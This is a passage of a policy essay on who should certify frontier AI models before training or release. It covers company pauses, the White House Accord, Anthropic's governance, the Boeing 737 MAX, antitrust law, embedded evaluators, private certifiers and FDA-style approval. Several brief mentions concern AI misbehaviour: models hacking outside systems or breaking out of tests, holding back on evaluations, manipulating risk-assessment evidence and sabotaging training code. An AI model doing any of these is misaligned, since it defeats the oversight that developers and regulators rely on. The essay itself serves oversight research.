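Developers have sometimes held models back voluntarily. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, from February to November 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic entered the market later.

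The clearest case so far is OpenAI's Astra model. Internal tests in early August 2026 showed large gains in its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of capability and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

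OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Many other experiments with Astra stopped until they could meet a stricter security standard. The new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing without an order from a regulator. It also decided itself when it had done enough, and has since released models in the Astra line.

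Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. To her, pacing means laboratories giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) adds that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

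Companies initiated all of these delays themselves. The delays are good evidence that executives can stop when they are worried, but much weaker evidence about what happens when safety staff are worried and executives are not.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the summer's incidents was to ask companies to strengthen their internal checks. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

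1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

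The accord gives the people who find faults a route to the board that doesn't depend on the managers whose work they are checking. A security team's warning would be harder to overlook if a committee of directors expected regular reports and an outside auditor could ask about it. This might have helped OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

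But none of the layers is required to stop a training run. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but the company could do that while training continues. There is also no common test of when controls are good enough. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large part in writing any test that emerges.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that advertised these controls without having them might be sued for misleading customers or investors, but nobody could use the accord to make the company pause. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David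 Sacks took it as a sign the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The fourth layer depends on directors who will reject a profitable plan. Anthropic has done more than most companies to make that possible. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes how its system is meant to work.

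Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote. They hold it through a company of their own, and their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this vote.

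As a result, ordinary investors have very little power to punish a delay. If Amodei postponed a model for six months and the share price halved, investors could sell their shares but not vote him out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that this could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but warns that it concentrates authority in a small group.

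The structure does much less in the opposite case, where the founders want to go ahead and the Trust thinks they shouldn't. The Trust could ask for an outside review or elect directors willing to replace the chief executive, but both take time, and a training run might finish first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, which might make them side with the Trust, but they also own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind.

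Commercial pressure can come from suppliers as well as shareholders. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company has $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a delay of a few weeks or months. But it must pay for most of the computers whether or not it has a new model to sell, and a long halt would be far more expensive. A certifier would most want to control the use of AI to improve AI, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan also depends on it, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals without it.

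Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The November pause gives some support to the first claim, but it doesn't test the Trust, because the chief executive wanted the pause.

OpenAI's board faced a test of this kind in November 2023, when its directors, who then controlled the company through a nonprofit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted him to be candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and two other directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, and the board explained its decision badly. Even so, the board had full legal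 authority over the company and could not use that authority against the combined wishes of the staff and the largest investor. Anthropic's trustees would probably face the same combination of staff and investors, along with founders who hold a majority of the general vote.

### The case for trusting developers, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can examine how they trained a model, read its internal activity and talk to the engineers who noticed something odd. Giving outsiders the same access takes time, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI announced a decision about Astra within a few days of getting worrying test results, and it paused much of its research immediately after the Hugging Face attack. An outside agency could have acted that quickly only if it were already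 working inside the company.

These advantages matter less if the people with the knowledge leave or don't speak up. By August 2026, OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, and other senior safety staff. People change jobs for many reasons, so the departures prove little about any particular decision. But a developer that certifies itself has to keep such people and listen to them.

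Developers may also come to rely on knowledge that no person has checked. Claude, which belongs to the model family being assessed, reviewed the misalignment assessment for Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and manipulate the evidence. If that happened, Anthropic's staff would still have better access than outsiders but might understand little more than they do.

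The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' knowledge for decades. It could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets employees of companies such as Boeing do much of the certification work. Boeing employed about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they decided whether a design met the agency's rules.

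In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of an old Boeing design. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upwards. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known of the danger early. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest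 Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reached a related conclusion, that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. During development, Boeing had increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, but its certification documents treated the software in pieces. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the plane, but nothing it had seen gave it a good reason to do so.

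AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing had to follow detailed rules for aircraft, and a government agency could demand any document and ground the fleet. An AI developer writes its own rules, and usually no agency oversees the employee who signs off. If pressure distorted Boeing's judgement despite outside rules and oversight, it could easily do so at a company racing to release a model a few weeks before its rivals.

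The comparison with aviation has limits. Delegation was part of a very safe system, in which no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Airliner designs also change slowly, so an agency can learn from decades of experience with similar ones. A regulator of frontier AI would start with much less knowledge than the FAA and would depend even more on the companies it regulates.

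After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. Under a December 2020 law, the FAA approves individual representatives, who may speak to the agency directly, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. An AI developer could copy some of this now. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and a board member is among those who receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has also committed not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who objects to a release can take the matter to an outside authority only if the law provides one.

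### Competitors certifying one another

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, which is why Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise. If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind the others. Pachocki's common limits would work this way, and the companies could judge one another's progress towards the milestones, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to notice a rival's cheating. However, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel.

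On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will struggle if public statements are their only evidence. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show that they agreed. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. A written promise by the companies to stop at the same pretraining loss would be much easier to challenge.

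An agreement between developers might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the justices held that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers would have to argue that they were setting a technical safety standard, which courts judge more leniently by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. That argument is stronger for an agreement to use the same safety test than for an agreement to halt scaling.

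Courts have reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US government sued the major American carmakers, alleging that they had delayed equipment to reduce air pollution by agreeing not to compete in developing it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could make a similar mistake by agreeing on a monitoring standard that all of them already meet, which would leave no company with a reason to build better monitoring. They could also keep new competitors out by setting a standard that only they could afford to meet.

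Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for companies to share test methods and incident reports, which help each company judge its own models. It would help less with an agreement on when all companies must stop and when they may start again. If a government set those terms, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another.

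## Independent evaluators and expert panels

Outside evaluators have no models of their own to sell, so using them removes the most obvious conflict of interest in self-certification and most of the antitrust problems that arise when competitors judge one another. But evaluators start out knowing far less about a model than its developer does, and in most arrangements so far the developer has also chosen the evaluators and decided what they may see and how long they have.

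### A few days with a finished model

Until recently, developers who used outside evaluators usually gave them access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can inspect everything and retrain the model.

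The depth of access matters because a model that fails at a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may be holding back. An evaluator who can retrain the model has a way to find out which, while one who can only ask it questions often has to guess. Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a new test after a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access has risks. More people could leak a model's secrets, and an evaluator that works with several developers might carry know-how from one to another. They think companies could manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

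Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that more time with the finished model would still not be enough. The Hugging Face attack, for example, arose too early in development for such tests to catch. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the model. Apollo therefore favours embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed.

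### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company computers and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that much of the evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

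Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI, too, would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each has a narrower brief than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
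|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, using internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
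| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has access for six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

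The rules about talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

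The restriction on conversations is probably more serious than the one on messages. Boeing's authorised representatives apparently never told the FAA about the alarming MCAS test. An employee in that position could talk to an embedded evaluator, but not if the employer has to join the conversation first. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI embedded evaluators voluntarily and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged.

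The published terms give none of these evaluators the power to stop a training run, an internal use or a release. Transluce comes closest, because it has a route to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which has the authority to halt a release. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. But the committee has no duty to act on what Transluce tells it.

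OpenAI has also not asked any of the four to judge whether its models are safe enough to scale. If Apollo found no sign of sabotage but Transluce found that the tests for deception were poor, OpenAI would currently decide what the two results mean together. A panel of experts from several organisations could instead read all the evidence and vote on one question, much as official committees advise the FDA on drugs. Writing that question would again raise the difficulty of defining "adequate".

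### Who pays, and other forms of dependence

Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include expertise and independence, so evaluators should, for example, hold no equity in the company they assess. METR and Transluce take no money from developers for these assessments, although the developers cover computing costs. But Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said when announcing the contract that pooled or government funding would be better.

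An evaluator that turns down fees can still lack independence in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and he thinks much of METR would have to as well.

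METR's sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report a month later counts against the first charge, because a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to make it. His point about authority is harder to answer. METR works with most of the leading developers and acknowledges that they have given it access and free use of their models for its research. If a developer withdrew that access after a harsh review, METR's judgement would be much less valuable.

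### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research

The fullest product of this kind of access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI development, which directly affects how fast a certifier would have to work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

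The main estimate uses an index that combines many capability tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may not represent messier work.

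METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that estimate is right, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the pace of progress. The headline estimate was an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a certifier could not have determined from it alone whether AI had met that condition. The certifier would have had to look at the other evidence, which most readers can't do because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted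 material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research would help its rivals do the same. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had less trouble with its earlier review of four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the review left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

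Secrecy would matter less if the certifier could act on what it saw. The FDA, for example, can refuse a drug because of trade secrets that the public never reads. METR has no such authority and can influence decisions only through what it tells other people, so every redaction reduces its influence.

Even so, outsiders learned that Anthropic was less sure about the speedup from AI than its public wording suggested, which they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. Its public risk report in August said the speedup was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with nearly the same numbers but more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated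 that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### What follows an unfavourable review

In May, METR found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not support Anthropic's conclusion. The main consequence was a revised report, and METR's reviews did not affect what Anthropic could do with the model. METR wrote a second review to cover Anthropic's planned changes, published both reviews, and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as originally written. This is a good defence against a company that revises its report after criticism and then advertises the more favourable review.

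In a similar case in November, METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that a threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. METR's work may have hastened Anthropic's announcement to investors five days later, but Anthropic had the same data and could have reached its view on its own. Either way, METR's finding did not oblige Anthropic to pause.

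An evaluator that a company ignores can complain in public, ask the board to intervene, or leave. Threatening to leave gives the evaluator more leverage than leaving, which would attract attention only once and remove a critic from inside the company.

### Licensed private certifiers

A law could give evaluators firmer standing. In the most developed proposals, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do and cannot rewrite rules fast enough. They say private bodies competing for business could hire better experts and keep their standards current.

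*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification. A licensed certifier would check that a developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands. In exchange, the developer would get protection from tort liability for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The government could license any number of certifiers, so that different approaches compete. Ball wants certifiers to oversee whole companies instead of particular models, because models change almost weekly and definitions of a "frontier model" go out of date. Company-wide oversight suits the problem of scaling because it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

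The scheme's reward, a shield against lawsuits over misuse, gives a developer little reason to have its model's alignment certified. Companies fear these lawsuits when a customer uses a model to commit fraud or attack a computer system, but no customer has misused a model that breaks out of a test by itself. The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can decline to take part and continue training.

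AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises several versions that lawmakers have since tried. California's SB 813 would have offered a liability shield to developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a more cautious law in the spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification by one of them helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

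The federal FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would come closer to making training depend on outside approval. The largest developers could no longer opt out of audits. They would have to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Government officials would still have to decide whether to stop training, whereas Amodei's outline of a law would let licensed private testers block it themselves.

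In all of these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its certifier. The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI also publishes, objects that this rewards leniency. If one of three licensed certifiers regularly tells developers to wait another two months, they can take their next contract to either of the other two. The strict certifier loses business and the others notice, even if nobody offers or accepts a bribe.

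### Evidence from pollution auditors and credit ratings

Economists have tested this objection in a field experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something else, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system for two years. For the other, they made several changes at once:

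- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements;
- a separate technical team went back to a random sample of sites and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that auditors had been lenient because of the old arrangement, not because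 the trade attracted dishonest people.

Emissions from factories in the reformed group also fell modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Those factories faced the most serious penalties, because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity or close them. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

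Credit ratings provide weaker evidence over a longer period. Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to sell their ratings to investors but later began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's switched for corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

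The agencies later gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by American mortgages. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Agencies paid by investors would have made some of the same mistakes, because house prices fell further than almost any forecaster had expected and the agencies' models were poor. The 1970s comparison is better evidence that who pays affects ratings, but no one assigned the payment rules at random, and other things about the two agencies may have changed in those years.

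Competition does not seem to have solved the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of the two established agencies rose and became less useful for predicting default. Competition among IVOs could improve standards, as their supporters expect, if customers wanted strict certifiers. But borrowers wanted high ratings, and a developer in a race similarly wants permission to continue.

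### Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks

The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to write into a law on IVOs. All frontier developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or compute use. A public body could then pick a certifier at random for each case and pay it a fixed fee whatever it concluded. A second team would repeat part of the work on a random sample of cases. Developers may resist this, as the rating agencies did. In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and borrowers still choose their agencies.

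Back-checks would be harder for AI than for smoke. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with another instrument and find out whether the auditor lied, but no instrument measures alignment. A second team could still rerun the tests and discover that the first had invented results, skipped work or interpreted every doubt in the developer's favour. However, if both teams use tests that the model can recognise, they will agree and may both be wrong. Bonuses for accuracy have the same weakness, because a certifier's accuracy may become clear only after a model has caused harm.

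Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Suppose four organisations are competent to judge a frontier model, but one has recently done paid work for the developer and another has just hired several of the developer's staff. Each of the remaining two would assess the developer about half the time, and would know that it will soon need the developer's cooperation again. The real situation is not much better, since METR and Apollo already appear repeatedly in developers' arrangements. If METR's methods had a serious blind spot, it could affect the assessments of several companies.

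A certifier that nobody can replace is also difficult to punish. The world's largest companies depend on four big accounting firms for their audits. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction over its work for Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and US prosecutors settled for a $456 million fine and outside monitoring instead of a trial that might have destroyed the firm too. A government with only three competent AI certifiers would similarly hesitate to revoke the licence of one of them.

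The AI Frontiers essay would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of relying on certifiers for hire. An insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be strict that a certifier paid a fee lacks. This would work best for harms that are large but that the insurer can afford to cover. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little extra reason to worry about a disaster that would cost ten times as much. It also has no past claims to use in pricing coverage for the worst outcomes.

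Access may also be a bigger problem than money. METR and Transluce already work without fees from the developers they assess, but they depend on them for access. A pooled fund would not have changed what Anthropic redacted in November, or given Transluce the final decision on what it may examine at OpenAI. Even with a guaranteed income and a randomly assigned client, an IVO would need a legal right of access to the client's models, records and staff, and an authority able to enforce it.

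## A regulator with a veto, on the model of drug approval

The FDA has a right to see a company's test results and the authority to keep its product off the market. AI evaluators have neither power. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Many agencies have only one of the two powers. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each strengthens the other, because a company takes testing rules seriously when it can't sell its product without meeting them.

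### How the FDA approves a drug

Before a drug company tests a new drug in people, it sends the FDA the results of its laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, and the agency can halt it later by imposing a "clinical hold."

Human trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, most of them healthy, to find out which doses are toxic. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Only about one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market.

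The company then submits an application with all of its data. FDA staff review it, often redo the statistics from individual patients' records, and may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. They approve a drug for a stated use (an "indication") and agree with the company on a label that covers doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses ("off-label"), but the company may not advertise it for those uses. After approval, the company must report side effects and often has to run more trials. The FDA can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

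Much of the system's force comes from keeping a drug off the market until the FDA approves it. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Since 1962, it has needed the agency's approval and has had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe. The waiting periods some people propose for internal AI deployment resemble the 1938 law, since the developer may go ahead when the time runs out, even if no one has concluded that the model is safe.

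The FDA also influences what evidence companies produce. A company can meet officials before Phase 3 and get their written agreement that a trial's design could support approval if the results are good. According to Carpenter and Ezell, these trials account for most of the system's cost, and companies run more of them than they would choose to because the regulator requires stronger evidence than they would. A company that makes most of its profit from new drugs also wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. AI developers would have at least as much reason to behave well, because their models go out of date within months.

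The agency has less leverage over a drug it has already approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of better monitoring later could similarly find that the developer doesn't follow through.

### What the stages would be for a model

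*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce approval regulation gradually. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, their security and their plans for testing. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, and would block it unless assured that the risks were low enough. Developers would need a second approval before release, when the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments would enforce these rules by controlling who may accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) also proposes requiring approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, but only for the largest projects.

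Drug approval suggests further steps between those two gates. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer whose model C4 was to help train C5, now needs a regulator's approval for C5 itself.

| Stage for a drug | A possible equivalent for C5 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests of C4, and of small models trained by the method planned for C5 |
| Permission for human trials | Permission to train C5 |
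| Phase 1 | A few staff test C5 in a sandbox without internet access |
| Phase 2 | Several hundred staff use C5 for ordinary work under close monitoring |
| Phase 3 | Several thousand customers send tasks, which Calder assigns at random to C4 or C5 for comparison |
| Application and review | Calder submits its safety case, with the raw records behind it |
| Indication and label | The regulator lists the permitted uses and the monitoring that each requires |
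| Monitoring after approval | Calder reports incidents and repeats the tests |
| Withdrawal | Calder shuts off access to C5 |

An indication would let the regulator set a different standard for each use. The regulator might allow C5 to answer customers' questions but not to write the code that trains C6, where subtle sabotage could do more damage. Off-label use would be a bigger problem than in medicine. A doctor who prescribes off-label can be sued or lose their licence, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that no comparable profession stands between the maker of an AI and its user. For AI research inside the company, Calder would be both maker and user. Its engineers could start using C5 to work on C6 without anyone outside noticing, unless the regulator could inspect the company's records.

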